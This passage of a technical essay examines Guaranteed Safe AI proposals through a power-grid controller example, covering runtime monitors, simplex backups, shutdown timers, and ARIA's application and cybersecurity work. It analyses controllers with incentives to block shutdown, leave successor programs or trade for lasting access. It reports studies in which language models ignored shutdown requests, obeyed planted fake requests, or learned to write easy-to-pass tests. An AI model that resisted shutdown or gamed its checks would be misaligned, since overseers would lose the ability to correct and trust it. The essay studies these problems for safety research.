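This method would fail if three meters had the same software bug. Dalrymple argues in a 2022 post that model checking already rules out policies that tamper with physical sensors, because the check covers the entire world model. But it can rule out only the kinds of tampering that the model describes.

### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

The monitor in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis would track the sensor readings and state estimates that the safety certificate relies on. This is more useful than a general search for anything odd. If the proof assumes that demand never changes by more than 50 megawatts in a minute, the monitor should watch for larger changes, because a single change of 60 megawatts in a minute means the proof no longer applies.

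Assumptions about probabilities are much harder to monitor. Suppose the proof assumes that a new inverter trips in at most one grid fault in 1,000, but the true rate is one in 50. One trip could be bad luck, so the operator raises the alarm at the second. On average, the second trip comes after 100 faults. With two faults a week, the operator would rely on an invalid proof for about a year.

Some modelling errors give no warning. If a model misses the fact that inverters trip together only in severe storms, the data will match the model until the first such storm, and the alarm may then come only when the blackout does. Modellers should therefore write assumptions as hard limits that a sensor can check in time, and leave wide margins where that isn't possible.

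An alarm is useful only if the system can respond to it safely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the system needs a trustworthy backup. In the paper's self-driving car example, the backup has a smaller core specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. It might ignore the arrival time and aim only to stop the car without hitting anyone.

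In the longer term, the monitor's data should improve the model. Delgrange describes safe policy improvement, in which an agent keeps every world model consistent with its data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. If conditions change and the safety margin shrinks, the verifier can reject risky updates and direct the agent to collect more data. So far this approach needs a lot of data and works mainly for small problems with a limited number of states.

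### A backup that is always ready

The simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, combines a capable but untrusted controller with a simple backup. In the original design, engineers prove in advance that the backup is safe. The black-box version, which both Dalrymple's thesis and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggest, needs no such proof for either controller. Instead, software checks at every step that a safe way out will still exist afterwards.

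Suppose the cable to the neighbouring region could fail at any moment. The region would then be 30 megawatts short until its reserve turbines started, which takes up to 20 minutes. The batteries can cover that gap if they hold at least 10 megawatt-hours. The AI controller earns money by selling battery power at 30 megawatts, which drains the batteries by 0.5 megawatt-hours a minute.

The batteries hold 10.6 megawatt-hours, and the controller proposes to sell for another minute. That would leave 10.1, which is enough to cover a cable failure, so the checker allows it. A minute later the controller proposes the same again. That would leave only 9.6, so the checker refuses and the backup stops the sales.

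The argument that this stays safe is an induction:

1. The operator starts the system only when it has a backup plan that the checker has already approved.
2. At each step, the AI controller proposes a command and the backup proposes a plan for what to do afterwards. If the command followed by the plan is safe in every case the model allows, the system carries out the command and saves the new plan.
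3. If the check fails or takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the plan it saved earlier. The checker approved that plan all the way to the end, so the rest of it is still safe.

Either way, the system finishes the step with an approved plan, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The plan has to end in a state where the system can remain safely, such as one with the reserve turbines running. A bad backup can't cause harm, because its plans will fail the check. In simulations, this design prevented collisions between groups of F-16s even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

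The method also makes modelling easier, because the checker only needs to predict what could happen in the next 20 minutes or so, rather than a whole week, starting from a state the sensors have just measured. However, it still checks a model rather than the real world. If the three battery meters from the earlier example put the charge between 9.9 and 10.2, the checker has to assume 9.9 and start the backup.

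Probabilistic checks also weaken the induction, which is conclusive only if every check gives certainty. If each approved step carries a one-in-a-million risk of harm, the risk over a week of one-minute steps could be as high as 1%. The checker also has to finish within the minute. If it doesn't, the saved plan takes over, and only performance suffers.

A better backup gives the AI more freedom. If the reserve turbines could start in five minutes instead of 20, the batteries would need to hold back only 2.5 megawatt-hours, and the controller could trade the rest. A poor backup would intervene so often that the AI would be of little use.

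Older simplex designs left the backup in control permanently after a switch. Later ones return control to the AI and retrain it on the commands that the monitor rejected. But two controllers that are each safe alone can be unsafe when the system switches back and forth between them, as with the spring whose stiffness changes at the wrong moments. Ammann's 2026 thesis therefore calls for certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup as one system.

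The 2025 ARIA call for proposals is less strict. Its backup policy takes over when verification fails. This policy has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations but performs somewhat worse. The verifier may use an estimate of each action's risk and reject any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. If that estimate has no proven margin of error, the induction above no longer gives a guarantee.

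### What happened on real machines

Few researchers have verified a neural controller in a model and then measured how it performs on hardware. In a 2020 case study, Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues trained a dozen neural networks to steer a small racing car using a laser scanner. The verification tools could handle about 40 laser rays, whereas a typical scan has 1,081. On the real car, networks that passed verification also tended to drive safely where conditions resembled the model. But the real scanner had faults that the model didn't include, so the proofs didn't cover them.

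This is roughly what the theory predicts, which is encouraging, but a dozen networks on one small car can't show that the real failure rate is anywhere near 1 in 10,000.

Proofs about software have held up in tougher tests. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. The proofs covered only the software and did not extend to how the helicopter flies.

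The most impressive controllers trained in simulation come without any proof. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation fitted to real data. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that adding three springs to the simulation approximated it well enough. The robot won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never played, beating all the beginners and losing to all the strongest players. The springs have no certified margin of error, so nobody can predict which shots they will model inaccurately.

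Racing drones have done even better. Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, learned to fly in a simulation that its developers had corrected using data from real flights. In 2023 it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions in a knockout race, using a neural network that sent commands directly to the motors. Swift won most of its races despite losing four of the 25 (16%) by hitting a gate, but that crash rate would be far too high for a system controlling a power grid.

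Google's data centres are a closer comparison with the grid. In 2018, the company let an AI system adjust the cooling every five minutes. A local control system checked each command against safety limits, and operators could take over at any time. The system cut cooling energy by about 30% on average. It learned from operating data instead of a verified simulation, and the savings don't measure the risk of a rare failure. Still, the case shows that an untrusted controller can be useful inside simple limits.

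In the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, the human pilot is the untrusted controller. The system predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, waits until the last moment, then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It has saved more than ten pilots. The backup works well partly because it performs only one simple task and the terrain doesn't adapt to it.

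A grid operator could begin by running the verified controller alongside the existing one without letting it act. Engineers would compare the model's predictions with what happens and correct the errors at no risk to customers. But this can't show how the grid and its users would respond to the new controller's commands. To find that out, the operator has to let it control equipment, ideally just a few batteries at first, with the old controller ready to take over.

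## Policies that expire and are derived again

A controller that has passed every check still goes out of date. After households buy batteries and a power station closes, commands that were safe in March may cause a blackout in November. The Open Agency Architecture therefore gives every policy a deadline by which it must stop, and the operator needs a current proof for whatever runs next.

A deadline does little if the controller gains by ignoring it. Dalrymple's fourth assumption, the time-bounded optimisation thesis, is that reinforcement learning can produce high-performing systems that stop on time and don't lock in their choices for the period afterwards. The claim about stopping on time has a short proof, at least for a system that maximises its reward perfectly, but the claim about lock-in is harder to establish.

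### A reward that ends on day seven

Stuart Russell used the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to explain why a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Dalrymple replied in December 2022 that a machine can still fetch the coffee today if it will be switched off tomorrow. His method makes the reward depend on the date.

Consider first a grid controller whose reward never ends. It earns one point for each good day, and each day of delay makes a point count for 1% less. At the end of day 7, its future points are worth

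0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 99

If there is a 5% chance that the operator will switch the controller off for good that night, removing that chance is worth about five points. The controller would gain overall even if it had to give up four good days to do so.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove a more general result. In a situation that its training didn't cover, their agent can shut down or move towards any of n states to which it can keep returning. If it discounts the future little enough, for each goal that fits its training and favours shutdown, n others favour staying on. With nine such states, 90% of the goals favour staying on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the assumption that training makes all these goals equally likely. He argues that a system that has learned not to steal a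 garden snake will probably leave an albino one alone too. His objection to the percentage is fair, but an agent whose reward never ends still has something to gain from staying on.

Now let the controller earn up to one point a day for seven days. If it is still running on day 8, it loses K points. Write V(t, s) for the most it can expect from the start of day t when the grid is in state s:

V(8, s) = 0 if the controller is off, −K if it is running

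V(t, s) = max over actions a of [ r(t, s, a) + E V(t + 1, next state) ]

Here r is the day's reward and E is the average over what might happen next. The calculation works backward from day 8, when the best possible value is 0, which the controller gets by being off. On day 7 it therefore picks whatever earns the most that day and still lets it stop at midnight. On day 6 it counts only days 6 and 7, and so on back to day 1. Surviving to day 8 never adds anything, so giving up even an hour of reward to survive lowers the total.

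If K were zero, the controller would have no reason either to stay on or to stop. Suppose instead that K is 7,000, a thousand times the most the controller can earn in the week. If it fails to stop with probability q, its expected total is at most 7 − 7,000q. If some policy is certain to stop in time, that policy gets at least 0. The best policy must do at least as well, so its chance of failing to stop can't exceed 1 in 1,000.

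The penalty must not start before the deadline. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design in which every state except shutdown has a negative reward. That agent shuts down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but useless. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, try to use such a drive by making shutdown an AI's only final goal, but they have to answer the objection that the AI would manipulate people into switching it off.

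Dalrymple calls his device a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button. Pressing a button takes a decision that the controller might influence, whereas the timer runs out at a set time whatever the controller does. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he offers the timer as his answer to the problem of making AI accept correction. It lets people change course periodically, provided that the safety specification has kept most of them physically and mentally intact.

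Between deadlines, the timer gives the controller no reason to accept correction. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the operator will switch it off at the end of day 3, which would lose it four days of reward. The expected loss is 0.8 days of reward, so the controller would gain by blocking the switch if doing so used up only half a day's reward. A grid operator should therefore put the off switch and the clock on equipment that the controller can't reach. Kolly and Segerie mention that people could delete the top-level policy before it expires and repeat the earlier steps, but they suggest this for malfunctions rather than misalignment.

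A trained network may not have learned the goal in the equations, so the proof should also show that the controller is off at midnight in every case the model allows.

### Short limits inside longer ones

The task policies have much shorter deadlines than the top-level policy that starts them. On the grid, a battery policy might get one minute to charge or discharge, after which the top-level policy would decide whether to start another. When the top-level policy reaches its own deadline, people would decide whether to start another. That deadline is a week in Kolly and Segerie's example but could be decades in the 2022 post.

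According to davidad, a founding coalition that chose a time limit of decades would be weighing the harm of being stuck with the policy against the time needed to solve a more ambitious form of alignment. Elsewhere he has put the limit at days. These are different proposals, because the deadline determines which schemes would increase the policy's total reward. Suppose the policy could give up 30 days of reward to gain control of the region's fuel supply, and would then earn 1% more every day. Over 20 years the extra reward would add up to about 73 days' worth, but over a week it would not make up for the 30 days lost.

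Dalrymple's 2023 list relies on this effect, since any attempt to gain power has to succeed before the timer runs out. The argument is good when the timer is set to a week, though it doesn't rule out schemes that succeed quickly. It is nearly useless when the timer is set to twenty years.

Kolly and Segerie add five other limits that the ideal system would have. A policy would act only within one part of the environment, such as a single battery site. It would work at one level of detail, so the dispatcher would set targets without controlling individual cells. It would leave complicated sensing and movement to smaller policies. Several policies would have to agree before the system acted, like the triple-redundant computers in aircraft. And policies would respect the boundaries of people and other existing entities. The limit to one part of the environment is the easiest to enforce on a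 grid, because a site's controller needs no connection to the other sites.

### What a deadline leaves open

At 11 p.m. on day 7, the batteries hold 30 megawatt-hours. The controller's reward depends on the week's costs, and energy left in the batteries at midnight adds nothing to that reward. So the controller sells power at 30 megawatts for an hour, which empties the batteries.

The safety specification may not prevent this. If the cable to the neighbouring region fails once a year on average, the chance that it fails in that hour is about 0.01%. A controller with a proven blackout risk of 0.31% for the week would still be well under a limit of 0.4%. The next controller then starts with no reserve, and a cable failure early on day 8 causes a blackout that no proof accounted for. A checker that tests 20 minutes ahead would catch the problem only if those 20 minutes could extend past midnight.

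The stakeholders can fix this by adding a condition on the final state. They could require at least 20 megawatt-hours at midnight, in which case the controller will probably leave exactly 20. Or they could count the remaining charge in the controller's objective, valued at the next day's expected price. That gives the controller an incentive to leave the batteries charged without giving it an incentive to still be running the next day.

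A more general condition is that the week must end in a state from which the backup controller could run the grid safely for another week. This covers missing charge and, if the model includes them, worn batteries and overheated cables. Control engineers use a similar rule in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans over a short window and each plan must end in a safe state.

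A condition on the final state can't replace limits on what happens during the week the policy runs. In his 2023 list, Dalrymple insists on scoring whole trajectories, because scoring only the result would let the ends justify the means. For example, a controller scored only on whether the batteries are full by midnight could fill them by cutting off a village's power all afternoon.

A final condition only partly addresses permanent effects. It can limit how much the insulation in a transformer has aged, but it can't undo a death on day 2. Some damage is also undetectable at midnight, such as a faulty software setting that matters only in the next heatwave. The proof therefore has to cover the consequences of the controller's actions beyond the period in which the controller earns reward. For slow effects, this requires the long forecasts that a short deadline was supposed to avoid.

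The controller might also leave a successor behind, possibly because of the penalty. If the shutdown has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and the penalty is 7,000, removing that chance lowers the expected penalty by 0.7 points, so the controller could gain by building a program to complete the shutdown. A larger penalty strengthens this incentive, which is another reason to rely on an external switch and keep the penalty modest.

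Trade could also give the controller a motive to allow effects that outlast its deadline. A battery owner's AI with long-term goals could offer cheap power this week in return for permanent access to the dispatch system. The controller would benefit before its deadline, and the other AI would keep its access afterward. Dalrymple accepts that a time limit does nothing to prevent such offers. A final condition can require that no program the controller started is still running and that none of its passwords or contracts remain valid. The operator can check this on its own computers but not on anyone else's.

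People's dependence on the system is the hardest thing to specify. After three years of reliable weekly controllers, the engineers who ran the old system may have retired. A formal condition can require the backup equipment to work, but it can't keep people in practice, so the operator has to run drills.

### Renewing the proof

If training and proof search for the next controller take three days, the modellers have to freeze the model at the end of day 4. That controller then starts its week with data that are three days old and finishes with data that are ten days old.

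When new data change the model, the demands must be restated to fit it. Software can do some of this without human help, for instance when a site gets a new name. But if the model starts to distinguish planned outages from accidental ones, only the households can decide whether their one-hour limit applies to both.

A change in the model does not always invalidate the old certificate. In the frequency example, the barrier at 0.2 holds because halving the deviation and adding a push of 0.1 gives 0.2/2 + 0.1 = 0.2. If new data show that the pushes never exceed 0.08, the certificate is still valid, because it already covers pushes of that size. If the pushes can reach 0.12, a deviation of 0.2 can grow to 0.22, and the certificate is no longer valid. A new barrier at 0.24 works with the same controller, since 0.24/2 + 0.12 = 0.24.

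The operator should therefore first recheck the existing controller in the new model, since retraining it would mean verifying the whole network again. If the proof consists of contracts between parts, the checker can skip every part whose model and contract haven't changed. Given new data about three of 200 battery sites, it would recheck those three, then anything that relies on a guarantee they no longer meet. This works only if the tools record which parts of a proof depend on which parts of the model. If the proof were a single long argument about the entire grid, the checker would have to check all of it again.

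Weekly renewal also means 52 decisions a year, and people who approve something every week soon stop reading it. It would be better to renew a policy automatically if its proof still passes and no demand has changed its meaning, and to hold a vote otherwise. The stakeholders should also limit the total risk for the year, because a blackout risk of 0.4% a week adds up to as much as 19% over 52 weeks, even if every weekly certificate is valid. Keeping the year's risk below 1% requires a weekly limit of about 0.02%.

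Renewal can accidentally give controllers a long planning horizon again. If developers train controllers on simulated years and score each year as a whole, training will favour anything a controller does in week 1 to secure its renewal, because it raises the score. Dalrymple requires that training not credit choices made before a pause with rewards that come after it. Operators could cause a similar problem without training by keeping whichever controllers customers find hardest to give up.

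### If nothing has passed by midnight

If the proof search runs out of time or the stakeholders vote no, the operator can't leave the old controller running, because its certificate covers only seven days and its training penalises it for staying on.

Each week, the operator could obtain a controller with a two-week deadline and plan to replace it after one week. If a renewal failed, this overlap would leave a week to fix the problem. But the bound would be looser, because risk accumulates over the longer period, and the specification would be stricter, because the grid would have to be ready for a handover on any day of the second week.

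If the second week runs out too, the backup controller takes over. This makes it the disagreement point for every renewal, so battery owners who earned more under the old controller could vote against each new one to get it back.

Managers will feel the most pressure to extend an expired controller by hand when doing so is most dangerous, such as on the coldest night of the year, with a backup that nobody has used for months. The operator could require the same vote for any extension as for a new deployment, and have the backup start automatically in the meantime.

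### Shutdown buttons and short horizons

Before the deadline, a timer guarantees none of the conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for a "corrigible" agent. As Thorstad lists them, such an agent tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

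Thorstad also sets out a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that helps explain why shutdown buttons are difficult. An agent can press its shutdown button, prevent others from pressing it, or leave it alone. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent reasons by backward induction and doesn't care about tampering for its own sake. Such an agent prevents the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and presses the button itself if it prefers what follows a press. The grid controller fits the first case on day 3, when it prefers to stay on, and the second at midnight on day 7, when it prefers to be off. Dalrymple's timer makes this preference switch at a time people have chosen.

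Thorstad doubts that the theorem shows catastrophe is hard to prevent, because a request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would respond to it. This objection is somewhat persuasive for language models, but less so for a controller whose reward depends only on costs and blackouts.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good week to a bad one but has no preference between a week and a month. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to behave this way by running each one through the same small maze many times and reducing its reward when it keeps choosing the same length. In new mazes, the agents chose between lengths fairly randomly and collected about 74% of the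 coins available in the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for agents with ordinary training.

An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests whether language models trained this way will pay to postpone shutdown. In one prompt, a model is drafting a speech:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
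| Postpone it | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

Postponing raises the expected score but lowers the score in both columns, so a neutral agent should refuse. Over 500 such prompts, training cut the average probability of postponing from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama 3.1 8B. Even 23% is still far too high for a system that people need to be able to switch off. Neutrality might also help with successors. According to a comment on *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, neutral agents wouldn't use resources to hide the subagents they create, so people would probably notice them.

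Thorstad's main complaint is that neutrality hurts performance. A neutral agent that can live for either two steps or five picks the shorter life half the time, however many coins the longer one offers. A timer doesn't hurt performance on jobs that fit within the deadline, but it rules out longer jobs.

Current language models usually stop when someone tells them to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of unfinished programming work and gave seven models a tool for checking each request's signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%. Some models carried on after confirming that a request was genuine, because they hadn't finished the work. When Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95% of its budget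 and must stop, it replied that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This resembles the controller's last hour with the batteries, since a model that knows time is short may rush.

Without the signature tool, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of the requests on the second benchmark, compared with none before. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4%, but it obeyed 26 of 32 fake requests that the researchers planted in its files. With any button, someone has to establish who is pressing it, a problem that a timer avoids as long as nobody can tamper with the clock.

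Myopic training shortens the horizon to a single step. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested MONA, a method that rewards each step for its immediate result and for where an overseer thinks it is likely to lead, but never for what later steps achieve. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA prevented this. MONA also loses any good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. The payment for charge left in the batteries works in the same way, because how well the controller prepares for the future depends on how well people set the price.

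## Where formal models and checkable specifications are possible

An electricity grid suits the Open Agency Architecture better than most of the jobs people would like AI to do. In Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, seven criteria describe a good application for an early demonstration:

1. Scale: the problem comes in a series of sizes, from almost trivial to one that would be a game-changer if anyone could solve it.
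2. Known science: experts broadly agree on how the system works and can measure it in enough detail. The difficulty should come from the number of moving parts or, less ideally, from the cost of computing an answer.
3. Predictability: small differences in the starting conditions don't swamp the forecast.
4. Need for trust: failures are serious, and unreliability is keeping AI out.
5. Bias: the data and models have no systematic bias, or the developers have a plan to stop the system from amplifying it.
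6. Value: automated control at large scale could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.
7. Baseline: people already handle large cases somehow, even if roughly or expensively, so there is something to compare with.

Developers can find out how large a system their proofs can cover by working on power grids of increasing size. An engineer can work out the right answer for two generators and one town by hand and check the software against it. Existing programs routinely handle a regional grid, but a national grid with millions of household batteries may be too large for them.

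Even a model of a power grid can be biased. If the modellers estimate evening demand from smart meters, and poorer districts have few of them, the model may underestimate demand in those districts. A controller that relies on the model would then hold too little power in reserve for them, even if its proof is valid.

Predictability depends on whether errors shrink or grow. In the earlier frequency example, the controller halves any deviation at each step, so it also halves any error in the measurement of that deviation. After ten steps, about a thousandth of the error is left. In an epidemic model, errors grow. If each infected person infects between 1.2 and 1.4 others, one case leads to between 6 and 29 new cases in the tenth round of infections and between 38 and 837 in the twentieth.

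A health agency may still be able to control an outbreak that it can't forecast. If a measure prevents 40% of infections, each infected person infects between 0.72 and 0.84 others, so the outbreak shrinks even at the top of that range. A checker could verify this calculation, but not that people will follow the measure closely enough to prevent 40% of infections.

Dalrymple's list omits a condition that matters as much as the others: people must be able to write a specification that a checker can use and that covers the harm they care about. Without it, the criteria give roughly these results for seven possible uses:

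| Application | Criteria in doubt | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity dispatch | None seriously | The physics is well understood, grids come in every size, and operators already have controllers to compare with. |
| Pharmaceutical supply chains | Known science | Stocks and deliveries are easy to count, but the records belong to many different companies. |
| Clinical trials | Known science, bias | Statisticians understand trial designs, but nobody knows in advance how patients will respond to a new drug, and older trials may have left out some groups. |
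| Epidemics | Known science, predictability, bias | Errors grow, people change their behaviour, and case counts depend on who gets a test. |
| Household robots | Known science, predictability | Engineers can model a robot's arm, but every home is different, and children and pets do unexpected things. |
| DNA synthesis | Known science | Software can compare an order with a list of known pathogens, but nobody can predict everything an unfamiliar sequence would do in a body. |
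| Network security software | None seriously | The code and the processor's rules determine what a program does, and existing products provide a baseline. |

### What the application teams did

Dalrymple originally planned to fund applications last. After critics questioned whether anyone would use the method, he scheduled a first phase earlier so that future users could influence the tools. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for ten teams in its call for proposals and planned a second phase of £8.4 million about a year later. Nine teams across the UK took part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). If they shared the whole £5.4 million, each got £600,000 on average. ARIA gave energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples of suitable domains.

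In the first phase, before the programme's software existed, teams were to find out what users needed, collect data, design tests, and draft models and specifications by hand.

ARIA's programme page describes one team, SAILS, which studies pharmaceutical supply chains. SAILS is led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, who run the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

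A small example shows why so many interviews were worthwhile. Suppose a hospital uses at most 40 doses of a drug a week, and a delivery takes at most three weeks. If software places an order as soon as the stock falls to 120 doses, the hospital can't run out before the delivery arrives. The proof is a single multiplication, but only people who handle the deliveries know whether three weeks is the longest they take. If a closed border could delay a delivery to five weeks, the software would have to reorder at 200 doses, and more doses might expire.

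The SAILS work supports the idea that people can model such a business, but it doesn't yet test the harder claim that an AI controller with a proof would do the job better than the current system. Dalrymple had wanted at least one organisation to keep such a system in real use. ARIA has since dropped the second phase for physical applications because frontier AI advanced faster than it had projected. The existing teams can finish their projects, and a few may get extensions.

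### Why cybersecurity came first

ARIA now directs most of its application funding to cybersecurity. Its May 2026 call for proposals offered £20 million to teams that use AI to build security software and prove that it has the properties they claim.

Software is easier to model than a grid because it handles a finite number of bits by fixed rules. ARIA limits its claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending bits to a machine. Such an attack succeeds when some input puts a program into a state its designers never intended. If a proof rules out all those states, no such attack can succeed.

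Some specifications are also very short. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann describes how the developers of the proof language Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a very common compression library, in Lean. They proved that for every file x:

decompress(compress(x)) = x

This specification guarantees that no data are lost. But a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it, so even here someone has to ask what the specification leaves out.

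Feedback is much faster too. ARIA's security teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, and then an independent red team of hired attackers tries to break it for a week. The security teams spend the last week studying the results and choosing the next target.

The need was urgent because AI had become good at finding security flaws. ARIA cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Ammann argues that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also need time to install each fix. If a proof ruled out a whole class of bugs, defenders would no longer have to race attackers to fix those bugs in the verified part of a system.

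AI has also become better at writing verified code. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, language models produced code with a valid proof for 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Claude has since written proofs about 123 real libraries, which go well beyond these benchmark tasks.

Formal proofs can address only some cybersecurity risks. ARIA excludes attacks that trick people, exploit wrongly configured systems, tamper with suppliers' products or measure physical signals from the hardware. It estimates that pure cyberattacks cause only 30–40% of the total cost, so even perfect proofs about all software would not prevent most of the losses. Many processors also lack formal specifications. Their instructions are defined only in hundreds of pages of prose, which chip designers sometimes interpret differently.

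### A firewall with a proof

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. A firewall filters the messages that pass between a network and the outside world. His would secure connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control that once used dedicated wires and now run over the internet.

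On the grid, one such device could stand between the control room and a battery site. Its specification would need at least two parts:

- If a message is malformed or doesn't come from an authorised sender, the firewall drops it.
- If a message is well formed and authorised, and it reaches the firewall, the firewall delivers it.

Without the second part, a firewall that blocked everything would pass.

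One of the six example targets in ARIA's call, a verified control plane for WireGuard, does a job closely related to a firewall's. WireGuard is a system for private connections over the internet, and the control plane decides which devices can find and contact one another. The specification is that only authorised devices can ever do so.

The proof would work by induction, showing that an empty network meets the specification and that every operation preserves it, including adding a device, changing its keys and removing it. If the software deleted the key on a departing engineer's laptop but not the one on her phone, the removal step would violate the specification, and the proof would fail before anyone could exploit the mistake. The proof assumes that WireGuard's encryption works and that whoever issues identities gives them to the right people.

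A firewall of this kind would support an assumption that the controller's own safety proof relies on, that the batteries receive commands only from that controller. It can't determine whether a command is wise, so if an authorised controller tells every battery to discharge at once, the message goes through.

### The helicopter trial

The main precedent is DARPA's HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, who led it, is now ARIA's chief executive. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes tests on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

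A red team first spent six weeks with the original vehicles and their source code, and found serious flaws in every vehicle. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

Engineers then replaced the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new software was memory safe, which rules out many common attacks. They also proved that it dropped malformed messages and messages without valid credentials, and that it eventually acted on every valid message it received. The red team had another six weeks and all the source code, but couldn't break in.

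In the next, harder test, the engineers put an unverified camera program on the same computer as the verified code that communicated with the ground. The seL4 microkernel kept the two apart. This time the red team started with full control of the camera program's side, and still couldn't get out of it or disrupt either aircraft. In one test, it attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight. The attack destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter flew on normally. The helicopter also flew with the new software, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

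Later, the engineers added a verified geofence, which overrides other commands to keep an aircraft inside a set area. Malware could not make the helicopter leave that area, whether a maintenance worker loaded it or it was already on a camera.

These are impressive results, especially because the attackers knew the whole design. They show that a small verified core can contain a much larger untrusted program, which is close to what people want to do with AI. But the engineers assumed that the hardware worked and that attackers couldn't touch the aircraft, and the proofs didn't rule out radio jamming. Six weeks of failed attacks by people a decade ago are also weak evidence about what AI could find today in the unverified parts.

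Fisher and colleagues compare seL4 with CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), and the comparison suggests which systems are easiest to verify. By their count, CompCert took three person-years to write and prove, while seL4 took 13, not counting the work on its proof tools. A compiler is correct if the translated program does what the original did, but nobody can describe a correct microkernel in one sentence. CompCert also works in more than ten independent stages, each with its own proof, whereas the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another. A short specification and separable parts would be good additions to Dalrymple's list.

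### A robot factory and a DNA synthesiser

Ryan Greenblatt's test case, a robot factory designed by a superhuman AI, fails several of the criteria. There is no scientific consensus about designs that people have never seen, and no comparable factory to use as a baseline. Engineers could still prove narrow claims, for example that every machine stops when someone enters its work area. That would prevent many accidents but wouldn't rule out sabotage, such as robots that behave normally until they receive a certain radio signal months after leaving the factory.

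The owner could require the AI to use only parts that engineers understand and can check separately. The factory would then be more like the grid, but the owner would lose the unfamiliar designs that made a superhuman designer attractive. Dalrymple can accept some of that loss, because in his 2024 thesis he aims for safeguarded systems that deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. The method can therefore fail for many jobs and still be useful. Greenblatt's objection remains strong if the robot factory is one of the jobs that people need done.

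Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a program-testing library with about a million users, makes a broader case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One example is a proposal, which Hatfield-Dodds attributes to Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and a full proof would need quantum chemistry far beyond present methods.

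AI may shorten the thousand years, but it can't remove the need for experiments on living cells, which take time. For the proposal as Hatfield-Dodds describes it, the objection seems decisive. Two claims about the same machine are easy to confuse here:

| Claim | What the proof has to model |
|---|---|
| The machine refuses any order that contains a sequence on this list | The screening software |
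| Nothing the machine makes can harm a person | The human body, and every organism that could carry the DNA |

Programmers could prove the claim about the list today. The proof would be valuable, although a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would still pass.

Tegmark's demonstration in the talk *Provably Safe AI* also involves an exact task, addition, which has a complete specification. He and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used software to extract its method as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. Tegmark's larger aim is to make harms such as a designed pandemic impossible under the laws of physics, but nobody has a comparable specification for a pandemic.

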